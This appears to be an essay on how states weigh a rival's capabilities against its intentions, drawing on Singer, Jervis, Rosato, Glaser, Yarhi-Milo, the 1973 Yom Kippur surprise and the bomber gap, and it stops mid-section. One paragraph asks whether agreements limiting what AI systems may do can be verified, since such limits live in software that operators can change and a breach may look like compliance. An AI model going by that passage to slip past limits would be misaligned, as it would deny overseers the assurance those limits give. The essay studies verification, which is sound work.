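# Capabilities versus intentions in threat assessment and arms control, and what the distinction means for AI agreements

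## Capability, intention and threat

Threat assessment means judging which states or armed groups might harm a country. Intelligence agencies usually assess separately what the other side is able to do and what it plans to do. A state can have the means to do harm without intending to use them. Britain and North Korea both have nuclear missiles, for example, but officials in Washington see only North Korea's as a threat.

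Judged on hardware alone, Britain is more dangerous to the United States than North Korea is. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes yearly estimates of nuclear forces, credits Britain with 225 warheads and North Korea with 60. Britain puts all its warheads on the submarine-launched Trident missile (UK government, 2026). The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, gives Trident a range of roughly 7,400 to 12,000 kilometres, enough to reach the United States from the middle of the Atlantic. North Korea has few missiles that could carry a warhead that far. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that it has fewer than ten working intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), according to the Korea Daily article *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns*.

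American officials treat North Korea, not Britain, as the danger. Presenting the annual US threat assessment to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence, Gabbard (2026) named Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan as countries whose missile programmes put the American homeland within range. Britain appears nowhere in the statement. The United States even supplies Britain's missiles. Britain buys title to a share of a common pool of missiles, as the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in a written answer, *Trident Missiles* (2026), and the missiles go to a US submarine base in Georgia for maintenance.

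The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the same comparison in *Constructing International Politics* (1995): 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends. Wendt concluded that material capabilities explain nothing by themselves, but the example doesn't support so strong a claim. Friendship explains why American officials don't worry about Britain's Trident missiles, but five North Korean weapons are alarming only because they exist and might reach the United States.

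### What the two words cover

A capability is what a state or system can do, whether or not it plans to do it. An intention is what a state plans to do in given circumstances. Gabbard distinguishes the two in assessing that China is building the ability to seize Taiwan by force but will probably seek conditions for an eventual peaceful reunification.

The words "in given circumstances" matter because most intentions are conditional. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries' plans, sorts adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. An opportunistic state wants more power and may have plans to seize an opportunity, but it holds back while it expects heavy losses. Such a state can stay peaceful for ten years and then attack without any change in its intentions.

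People often confuse intention with four other things. One is motive, the reason behind a plan. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that a state content with its place in the world may still try to control land or resources abroad because it fears losing supplies in wartime. He thinks this fear partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Greed and fear can therefore produce the same intention to invade a neighbour.

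Doctrine describes in general terms how a country's armed forces expect to fight. It covers many possible wars without committing the government to any of them, and practice can come to differ from it. China has long kept its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense now thinks China may be putting warheads on a few mobile missiles during exercises. If so, the routine has changed, but outsiders still do not know what China's leaders would do in a crisis.

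A contingency plan prepares an option for a case that may never arise. Officers write such plans even for wars that their governments hope never to fight, so a stolen war plan proves only that somebody prepared an option. A government has an intention when it has also decided to use the option if the case arises. Stated policy is what a government says it will do. A hostile government can issue the same reassuring statement as a peaceful one just as easily, which is why theorists call such statements "cheap talk". Scholars disagree about how well anyone can judge the real intentions behind them.

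### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer put the two questions into one line, in a paper called *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

*Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent*

The idea predates Singer, who published it in a form that people remembered. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on the formula and its use by intelligence agencies, finds British assessments built on the same two parts as early as 1928. Singer presented the formula in an argument about disarmament and, as Greenhough recounts in *The origin of threat assessment*, proposed that states hand their weapons over to the United Nations for safekeeping.

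Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either factor is zero, however large the other is. If the formula added them instead, a friendly country with a huge arsenal would still score high. Multiplication also makes the effect of one more weapon depend on who gets it. Ten more British missiles add almost nothing to the threat that Washington perceives, because it sees Britain's hostile intent as close to zero, while ten more North Korean missiles add a good deal.

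Suppose that threat is capability multiplied by intent, and that warheads are a fair measure of capability. For American officials to see North Korea's 60 warheads as a greater threat than Britain's 225, they would have to rate North Korean intent more than 3.75 times as high as British intent. With Wendt's figures of five and 500, the ratio would have to exceed 100.

It also follows that a threat can shrink through either disarmament or a change of plans. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended through a change of plans, when the Soviet Union fell but its weapons remained. A threat that shrinks only because hostile intent has faded can return without anyone building anything new. Russia still has about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile by SIPRI's estimate, and it is back on the American list of missile threats.

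Both factors in the formula are "estimated" because they are beliefs held by the state that feels threatened. Different observers can therefore perceive different threats from the same arsenal, and a government can arm against a danger that does not exist, as the United States did during the "missile gap" scare. Deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening punishment, also depends on how much harm each side thinks the other can inflict and how likely it thinks the other is to inflict it. Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail when the two sides hold different beliefs about either factor.

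The formula does not measure threat, because intent has no unit and a warhead count is a poor proxy for the harm a country could do. Vandepeer does not suggest that analysts ever multiplied capability by intent. In the most nearly literal reading, capability is the size of the harm and intent is its probability, so their product is an expected loss. Greenhough notes the similarity to the standard risk rating of probability times impact. Even in this reading, the factors are not independent. According to one school of thought that Yarhi-Milo describes, a change in a rival's armaments is evidence of its intentions. On that view, a new missile raises both factors, and an analyst who multiplies them counts it twice.

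The formula is still better than one that leaves out intent, as Lewis Richardson's 1919 equations for arms races did. As Fearon describes them, each state builds arms in response to a perceived threat, which depends on how many arms the other side has, and is held back by its own population's resistance to the expense. Under these equations, the United States would arm against Britain even if it saw no hostile intent.

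### Weapons leave traces

Outsiders can estimate capability better than intention. Large weapons take years to build, and the work is hard to hide because outsiders can find evidence of it in budgets, contractors, excavations and failed launches. Kristensen and Korda report that Sentinel, the next American ICBM, is running at least four years late, so the missile it is meant to replace must stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. China has dug three new fields of missile silos, and the US Department of Defense estimates that more than 100 of the silos now hold missiles.

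Intentions can change while capabilities stay the same. Leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, Jervis writes, since "minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power". Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) describes how the Trump administration's treatment of its allies led many in Britain to ask whether the country should depend so much on American maintenance of its Trident missiles. The British estimate of what Washington might do had changed, although the missiles had not.

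Estimates of capabilities can agree more closely than estimates of intentions. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda, who work mainly from public information, think the figure was closer to 4,400. The two estimates differ by less than 5 per cent, although Strategic Command had spy satellites and secret reports to draw on. Much better informed observers have disagreed more widely about intentions. Vandepeer cites a comparison by Matthew Perl of American and British assessments from around 1950, when the two allies shared sources and often whole reports. They agreed about what the Soviet Union could do but disagreed about what it meant to do. The Americans reasoned from communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to Soviet actions. One comparison cannot settle the matter, but we would expect this result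 if evidence about plans is thin and analysts use theory to make up for it.

Intelligence agencies also concentrate on what they can find evidence for. Yarhi-Milo expects them to prioritise a rival's weapons inventory, develop expertise in it, and then use that expertise to predict the rival's intentions. The foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011), a collection of essays for the American military, says that nearly everyone agrees intent is essential but that no coherent body of research on it exists.

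But some capabilities, such as skill, are also hard to observe. North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops to fight for Russia in the Kursk region in 2024, and Gabbard says that its forces gained experience of modern war. Foreign observers can count the soldiers, but they can only guess at what the soldiers learned. Morale is even harder to judge, since it may not show until the fighting starts. Software is also a capability, and satellites cannot photograph the tools with which North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Small groups are harder still to assess. Four men with home-made bombs carried out the London attacks of July 2005, in which 56 people died. Vandepeer's main argument is that a formula made for assessing states is too simple for such cases.

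Plans also leave visible signs once troops begin to move, although by then there may be little warning. Capabilities are easiest to observe, compared with plans, when weapons are big, slow to build and few in number. This difference shrinks as a capability comes to depend on what people know or on what a computer is running.

### What arms control does with the difference

Even a state with no hostile plans can frighten its neighbours, because many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis says they were right about that but overlooked how threatening their own fleet was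 to Germany.

One response is arms control, in which states, often rivals, agree to limit the weapons they have or what they may do with them. The parties seldom trust each other, so they need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each side is keeping the agreement. A state can collect some of this evidence through national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other sensors), which can watch another country without entering it. The other party can also supply evidence. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the two countries for years shared official data on their deployments. Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing its data in 2023, and the treaty expired without a replacement in February 2026.

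Breakout is a move from complying with a treaty to having a capability it forbids, and analysts measure it by how long it takes. If a country would need three years to build what a treaty forbids, other countries have up to three years after it decides to do so to notice the construction and respond. A limit on hardware can therefore protect a state that does not know what its rival intends, if the forbidden capability is slow to build and hard to hide.

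Artificial intelligence puts that condition in doubt. Kristensen and Korda can estimate China's arsenal at about 620 warheads, but on the use of AI in nuclear command systems they can report only the common assumption that it does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, and has no part in launch decisions. A data centre is as large and fixed as a silo field, but what the AI system inside it is permitted to do depends on software and instructions, which its operators can change in an afternoon without moving any hardware. Some proposed agreements would limit what AI systems are permitted to do, for example by requiring that a human make certain decisions, and a permitted system and a forbidden one may run on the same computers. Can states that distrust each other agree on such limits, and check that they hold, when a breach may look exactly like compliance from outside?

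## Whether a rival's intentions can be known

If governments could find out what their rivals planned to do, they would worry less about what those rivals were able to do, and they would know which policy to follow. Charles Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, separates greedy rivals from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages and showing resolve. Glaser thinks an insecure state is a harder problem because of the security dilemma, in which measures that would deter a greedy state can frighten an insecure one into arming further. A government that mistakes fear for greed may therefore make its rival more hostile.

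Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that great powers cannot tell what their rivals intend. He made the case in the journal *International Security* and summarised it in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2015), which includes Rosato's response. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021).

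Rosato defines a state's intentions as its plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He argues that few people know those plans, and those who do have reasons to hide them. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, which fits both peaceful and aggressive plans. Even a correct reading may soon go out of date, because plans change. Rosato concludes that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that another is peaceful. Each therefore arms and looks for allies, and the others respond, creating a rivalry that perhaps none of them wants. He calls such a rivalry between the United States and China "virtually inevitable" if China keeps rising.

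### Plans that few people know

Rosato writes that even in an open democracy such as the United States, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They face little pressure to disclose those plans, and they can lie if pressed. A government planning an attack has reason to look peaceful, but a peaceful government may also hide its plans, or appear more aggressive than it is, to deter attackers. Every government knows that the others have these incentives, so it discounts much of what they say.

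Rosato's opponents reply that states sometimes learn a rival's plans directly, because spies steal documents and leaders sometimes tell each other the truth in private. Rosato rejects this argument in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of the 2021 book. Robert Trager's book *Diplomacy* disputes many theorists' dismissal of private messages as cheap talk. In a roundtable on the book for ISSF, an online forum on international security, Todd Hall stressed Trager's argument that private diplomacy can convey real information about intentions. For example, a private threat may lead the other side to arm or find new allies, so a government has some reason not to make one idly.

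Better spying would still leave intentions uncertain, because a stolen war plan does not show what the leader has decided. Intentions also belong to individual minds, and Irfan (2023), reviewing Rosato's book in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, wants a clearer account of how the intentions of several leaders add up to the intention of a state. If a cabinet is divided, there may be no settled plan for a rival to discover.

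### Evidence that fits both kinds of plan

Most of the dispute is about indirect evidence. Glaser thinks states can learn a good deal about each other's motives. In *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), he asks why the major powers had not allied against the United States after the Cold War, although it was far stronger than any of them. He argues that Western Europe and Japan were confident that the United States wanted security and had no ambitions that could lead to a major war with them. China was less sure and was building up its forces. William Wohlforth had argued instead that the American lead was too large for any alliance to overcome. Glaser accepts that this mattered, but he thinks that if Europeans had believed the United States was hostile, a more unified Europe would have had the resources to match it.

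Rosato doubts that outsiders can identify a state's goals so easily. Scholars who have the documents still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. He adds that knowing a state's goals would not be enough to know its plans, because a state that wants only security may still plan to eliminate its rivals. But if states that want only security start wars less often than states that want territory, a rival's motive is some evidence of its plans.

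Glaser cites Owen on how a state's domestic ideology gives other states information about its motives, and Yarhi-Milo cites Haas for a summary of how a state's institutions can signal its intentions. One version of this argument is that other states can recognise more easily that a democracy is peaceful, because democracies work in the open and their institutions constrain their leaders.

Rosato answers that great powers have often threatened or fought others that shared their ideology. His main example is the First World War, in which he counts Germany as a liberal power that fought against four others, Britain, France, Italy and the United States. But for almost all of the war the German chancellor answered to the emperor and not to parliament, which weakens the example. Rosato also argues that elected leaders can get round a reluctant public, since they control information and have authority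 in security matters, and that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Many defenders of the "democratic peace" would accept that last point, because their claim is that democracies rarely fight each other.

Glaser also thinks that states can signal peaceful motives through international institutions. Rosato objects that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations required too little of their members for membership to reveal much about their motives. He writes that none of them required an explicit renunciation of force or allowed penalties for rule-breakers. This is overstated for the United Nations, whose Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against other states, except in a few cases such as self-defence, and lets the Security Council impose sanctions. But the permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves, so membership constrains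 them little, and a great power with aggressive plans can join as easily as one without them.

### Costly signals

A state can give others some evidence that it is peaceful by taking an action that would be a greater sacrifice for a hostile state than for a peaceful one. Theorists including Kydd and Glaser call such an action a costly signal. In Yarhi-Milo's summary of this work, an action is costly if it uses significant resources that the state cannot recover, or if it severely restricts what the state can do later. Withdrawing from a war abroad might qualify, as might accepting verified limits on offensive weapons. A military parade is expensive, but it is not evidence of peaceful or hostile intentions because a hostile state can afford one as easily as a peaceful state can.

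Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is hostile. The rival then scraps some of the missiles it would need for a surprise attack. The government believes that 90 per cent of benign states would do this in the rival's position, and that 30 per cent of hostile states would do it too, perhaps to save money or to deceive. Imagine 200 such rivals, half of them benign and half hostile. Ninety benign states and 30 hostile ones would scrap the missiles. Of the 120 states that did so, 30 would be hostile, which is 25 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

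*P(hostile, given the step) = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25*

A promise that both hostile and benign states would make does not change the estimate. If all 200 states promised not to attack, 100 of them would still be hostile, and the chance that the rival was hostile would stay at 50 per cent. Formal assurances, such as the one the Soviet Union gave in 1979 about the range of its Backfire bomber, have this weakness unless breaking them would bring serious consequences. Doing nothing can also be evidence. Seventy of the hostile states and ten of the benign ones would keep their missiles, so if the rival kept its missiles, the chance that it was hostile would rise to 87.5 per cent.

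Rosato objects that great powers rarely make significant cuts, because cuts may leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. This shows that the evidence is scarce, but a cut can still be informative when it happens. Suppose that only 9 of 100 benign states and 3 of 100 hostile ones would ever scrap the missiles. Three of the 12 states that did so would be hostile, which is again 25 per cent. The chance that a rival that kept its missiles was hostile would be about 52 per cent, close to the initial 50 per cent. Governments would then learn almost nothing in most years, but a great deal in the few years when a rival scrapped its missiles.

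Some of Rosato's opponents argue that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one. This holds if the clues are independent. A second step with the same odds would then lower the estimated chance of hostility from 25 per cent to 10, and a third would lower it to less than 4. But a hostile government that made one sacrifice to deceive would probably make the next one too. If it were as likely as a benign government to take the second step, the estimate would stay at 25 per cent.

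The weak point in these calculations is that the 90 and 30 per cent figures are guesses about how each type of state behaves, and there have been too few great powers to check them. An analyst who thinks 80 per cent of hostile states would scrap the missiles as a trick will end up at 47 per cent after the same event. Two analysts can therefore agree about everything the rival has done and still disagree about what it is planning.

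Rosato's claim is about confidence, and a state that sees a 25 per cent chance of hostility is not confident. Whether that chance is low enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear and still stop it. Strong powers surrounded Austria, which would already have been in grave danger by then, so Austrian leaders reacted to disturbances that the British could ignore. The two governments could reasonably have responded differently to the same estimate of another state's plans.

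### The problem of the future

A government could know its rival's present plans perfectly and still not know what the rival will plan later. Jervis mentions changes of mind and leadership, and Rosato lists shifts in the balance of power, new technology and realigned alliances as other reasons for a state to revise its plans. Glaser's example from 2003 has become less convincing for this reason, as British doubts about relying on American help with Trident show.

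Even if a state is certainly benign today, a small yearly risk of its turning hostile adds up. If the risk is 5 per cent a year, the chance that the state stays benign for ten years is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance that it turns hostile within the decade. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance that it turns hostile within the decade is about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true yearly rate for any real state.

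The same risk reduces the value of a costly signal over time. In the worked example, the missile cuts lowered the chance of hostility to 25 per cent. If a benign state has a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, and hostile states stay hostile, the chance of hostility rises to 55 per cent after ten years. Without the cuts, it would have been 70 per cent. If hostile states can also turn benign, at the same yearly rate, a state that is benign today has about a 33 per cent chance of being hostile in ten years.

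How much this matters depends on how quickly a government can respond. If it can notice a change in its rival's plans and rearm within a year, it mainly needs to worry about the 5 per cent risk for the coming year, and it can reassess the year after. The 40 per cent figure matters most to a government that must commit for a decade, or that would not notice the change until its rival attacked.

In his book, Rosato tests his argument on five pairs of great powers that are supposed to have trusted each other:

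- Germany and Russia, 1871–90
- Britain and the United States, 1895–1906
- France and Germany, 1919–30
- Japan and the United States, 1919–30
- the Soviet Union and the United States, 1985–90

These are hard cases for a pessimist, and Rosato concludes that in all of them the two sides remained acutely uncertain and competed for security. As Irfan recounts, Rosato thinks Britain stopped competing with the United States because it was short of resources, not because it trusted the Americans. Irfan is less persuaded by the Soviet case, since a country that could no longer afford to compete with its main adversary may no longer have been a great power. The cases also tell us more about whether leaders became confident of a rival's intentions than about whether they learned anything about them. Leaders can remain uncertain about a rival and still have good reason to think it less dangerous than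 they did five years earlier.

### When weapons are evidence of plans

Uncertainty about a rival's intentions leads to an arms race only if a state cannot protect itself without threatening others. Jervis asks two questions to determine when this is so, and their answers combine into four cases. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. The second is whether the weapons that protect a state can be distinguished from those that allow it to attack.

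| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell them apart** | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Weapons are no guide to plans. | Peaceful states can often be secure at the same time. The type of weapon is no guide to plans, but the level of spending is some evidence. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and others get some warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, so a state that buys them gives notice of its plans. |

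Europe before 1914 came close to the worst combination, in which attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. Leaders on all sides thought whoever moved first would win quickly, and they saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. They were wrong about the advantage, because trenches and machine guns favoured defence. Jervis thinks the safest combination was available in the first decade of the century, if leaders had understood the technology they had. Germany and France could both have built strong defences, and neither would have gained by striking first. The effect of weapons on a crisis depends on what leaders believe about them, even when those beliefs are false.

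Jervis argues that defence has had the advantage for most of history but has been hard to tell from attack, because armies and mobile guns usually supported fortifications. In those conditions, how much a rival spends gives some evidence of its plans. But a rival may spend heavily only because it is frightened, and a government that arms in response will frighten it more.

Missile submarines are Jervis's main example of a weapon that observers could classify. In 1978 he thought their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and the missiles could not find the other side's submarines. A state that relied on them could retaliate against cities but not disarm its rival, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. To disarm its rival, a state would need forces for hunting submarines, and it could show restraint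 by not building them. Improvements in missile accuracy have since weakened this distinction. The Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, is accurate enough to attack hardened silos, but the submarine that carries it looks much the same from outside.

Governments do infer a rival's intentions from the military strength it seeks. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, so it could not need more weapons for defence. At the London naval conference of 1930, the Japanese wanted 70 per cent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said that the lower ratio would allow the United States to attack, and that the Japanese would suspect the Americans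 of wanting to be able to do so. Jervis warns that such inferences can be wrong, especially because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

Defensive weapons are weaker evidence of a state's intentions than offensive ones. An aggressor also needs defences, to protect one border while it attacks across another. Hitler built a line of forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister said that Central European countries would feel very differently about their foreign policies once France could no longer enter Germany. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield. Peaceful states may need offensive weapons to recover lost territory or to help an ally.

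Rosato and Jervis draw different lessons from the disarmament conferences between the world wars. Rosato takes the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 as proof that states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis accepts that the delegates spent much of their time on the distinction and that no simple definition is possible. But he reports that most countries agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, argued that there were clear cases on both sides even if nobody could draw an exact line between them. Negotiators could build a treaty on the clear cases, although a country that wanted to avoid limits could always argue about the rest.

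States can also agree to keep forces that are better at defending than attacking. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet was too small to beat the Americans anywhere except near Japan, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases on the way. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Rosato counts this among the periods when Japan and the United States were acutely uncertain about each other. They still reached an agreement, so uncertainty about intentions does not make cooperation impossible.

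### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Governments do not always use the evidence they have. Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions before the Second World War, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under President Carter and during President Reagan's second term. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

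Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations. If observers judge a rival by its capabilities, their opinion should change when its forces grow or shrink. If they judge it by its behaviour, their opinion should change after actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as an invasion. An arms control treaty helps to separate the two, because observers who go by behaviour should change their minds when the rival signs, while those who go by capabilities should wait until the weapons are gone. The third explanation, her own, is selective attention, meaning that leaders and intelligence agencies look at different evidence. For each case she checked when opinions changed and which evidence officials cited as their reason.

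Two of the three cases should have favoured the other explanations. German forces grew at an unprecedented rate in the 1930s, which should have made capabilities decisive for British observers. Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of actions at the end of the Cold War that involved very great sacrifices, which should have made behaviour decisive in that case. Selective attention still fitted the three cases better than either alternative.

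On this account, leaders rely on their own theories and expectations, and on vivid information such as their impression of a foreign leader they have met. They may ignore a costly signal but give weight to a conversation in which the other side gave up nothing. A leader who already distrusts the rival can explain a concession as a trick or a response to economic trouble at home. This leader corresponds to the analyst in the worked example who thinks most hostile states would scrap the missiles too. But Yarhi-Milo also expects some leaders not to change their minds at all, whereas under Bayes' rule contrary evidence should always reduce their confidence at least a little.

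Intelligence agencies judged the rival's intentions mainly by its military inventory, as Yarhi-Milo had expected. During the Carter administration, the Soviet Union was modernising its forces, and American officials thought that by 1980 or 1981 it would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos. Soviet behaviour was harder to interpret. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear forces, and at the end of the year it invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo finds that the agencies' assessments in this case fit two explanations equally well. Analysts may have focused on weapons because they are the best evidence of intentions, or because analysts knew most about them.

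She also reports that leaders in all three periods gave little weight to whether a rival's weapons were offensive or defensive. So if a government chooses defensive weapons to reassure a rival, the rival's leaders may pay no attention to the choice.

All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of non-democracies do not allow the same kind of study. Leaders in Moscow or Beijing may weigh the evidence differently. Yarhi-Milo also did not test whether the judgements were correct, so her results do not show whether leaders who trusted their impressions did better or worse than analysts who counted weapons. A researcher who wanted to test this would first have to establish what Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions to be at the time.

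## Planning for the worst case

A government that has given up on learning what a rival plans can prepare for the most harmful action the rival could take. This is worst-case planning, in which the planner, by definition, does not weigh how likely that action is.

Suppose that a government loses 15 units by arming and 100 if it is attacked while unarmed. Its analysts put the chance of an attack at 10 per cent. Assume for now that if it arms it loses nothing more, because its forces either deter the rival or defeat it easily. If it stays unarmed, its expected loss is 10 per cent of 100, which is 10. If it arms, it loses 15 whether or not the rival attacks. A government that minimises its expected loss therefore stays unarmed, while one that follows minimax, the rule of minimising the greatest possible loss, arms because 15 is less than 100.

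The two rules give the same answer when the chance of attack is above 15 per cent. Below that they differ, sometimes absurdly. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected loss from staying unarmed would be 0.1, but a worst-case planner would still accept a loss of 15 to avoid it.

Caution and insurance both depend on how likely the harm is, so worst-case planning differs from both, though people often call it caution or compare it to insurance. A cautious government that distrusts its analysts' estimate of 10 per cent might double it to 20 per cent and arm. If the estimate were 1 per cent, doubling it would give only 2 per cent, and the government would stay unarmed. Householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose in fires, because a fire could ruin them. For the same reason, a government might accept a certain loss of 15 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 100.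 But householders would not keep paying the same premium if fires became very rare.

Planning only for the most likely outcome is also a mistake. In the example, peace has a 90 per cent chance, so a government that planned this way would stay unarmed even if an attack would mean a loss of 1,000. With a 10 per cent chance of attack, its expected loss would be 100.

So far the rival has not responded, but under the security dilemma it may see the new weapons as a threat and arm as well. Suppose it does, and its fear raises the chance of war to 20 per cent. If its new forces partly offset the government's, the government might lose 40 in an attack, on top of the 15 it has already spent. If they offset them completely, it would again lose 100 in an attack.

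| | Chance of attack | Loss if no attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay unarmed** | 10% | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| **Arm; rival does not respond** | 10% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Arm; rival partly matches it** | 20% | 15 | 55 | 23 | 55 |
| **Arm; rival fully matches it** | 20% | 15 | 115 | 35 | 115 |

If the rival responds partially, arming becomes a much worse choice on average, but a worst-case planner still prefers it because its worst-case loss is 55, compared with 100 for staying unarmed. If the rival responds fully, even a worst-case planner should stay unarmed. In that case, assuming the worst leads to an arms race only if the planner treats the rival's forces as fixed.

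### Why planners assume the worst

The least reliable number in the example is the 10 per cent chance of attack. If the true chance might be anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent, a planner cannot tell whether it is above or below the 15 per cent threshold. Wrongly staying unarmed is also the worse mistake, since a government that is attacked while unarmed loses 85 more than if it had armed, while one that arms needlessly wastes 15.

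American intelligence officers reasoned this way during the Cold War, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and diplomat. They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". In practice they leaned towards the most plausible of the bad cases, so they made some judgement of likelihood without putting a number on it. Two of the experts who discussed Garthoff's paper also wanted analysts to avoid assessing a rival's broader aims. Douglas MacEachin, who had run the CIA's analytical branch, thought Soviet intentions were impossible to know and that trying to assess them was the biggest trap in writing estimates. The political scientist Richard Betts thought estimates of forces were more useful.

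The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is the standard warning against relying on a judgement of a rival's intentions. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had called up the reservists who made up most of its army. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. That November the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) blamed the intelligence chiefs' stubborn attachment to "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

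Israel could see evidence of a coming attack. Egyptian troops were massing along the Suez Canal, and Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on 1 October and again the night before it began. But Egypt had also massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973, each time only for an exercise. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, testified that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time takes it for a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

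The conception was Israeli officers' guess about Egypt's intentions, based on its capabilities. Shalom (2024) describes the usual account, in which they reasoned that Egypt knew it was weaker and so would not start a war it could not win. They were right that Egypt lacked the bombers. But Egypt's leaders planned a smaller war, to take a strip of land across the canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and they had the forces for that.

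Both worst-case planning and an ordinary weighing of the odds would have led Israel to call up its reserves in October. One of the four build-ups ended in war, and 25 per cent is well above the threshold in the example. On the example's figures, the total loss would have been 60 with four call-ups and 100 with one unprepared attack. Nobody could have known the one-in-four figure in advance, but even an estimate of 15 per cent would have been reason to mobilise, and Zeira mistakenly treated the chance as close to zero.

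The commission also blamed Zeira's promise to the army that he could give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up. Reliable warning is very valuable. In the example, a government that could wait for a warning and then arm in time would lose 15 only in the 10 per cent of cases when an attack was coming, for an expected loss of 1.5. If the warning failed one time in five, the expected loss would still be only 3.2, leaving aside false alarms. But the greatest possible loss would go back up to 100, the outcome Israel suffered in 1973.

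The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions the commission's view that the conception caused the surprise, and points out that nobody can plan operations without working assumptions. This applies to worst-case planning too, since it assumes that the worst will happen.

### The bomber and missile gaps

The old intelligence estimates that the United States has published show how often its analysts overestimated threats. In the mid-1950s they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the public became alarmed about a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers to refuel other aircraft. The analysts also expected it to build a large tanker fleet so that its medium bombers could reach America. In 1954 they forecast 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviet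 air force, which then had no experience of refuelling in flight, acquired only about 70.

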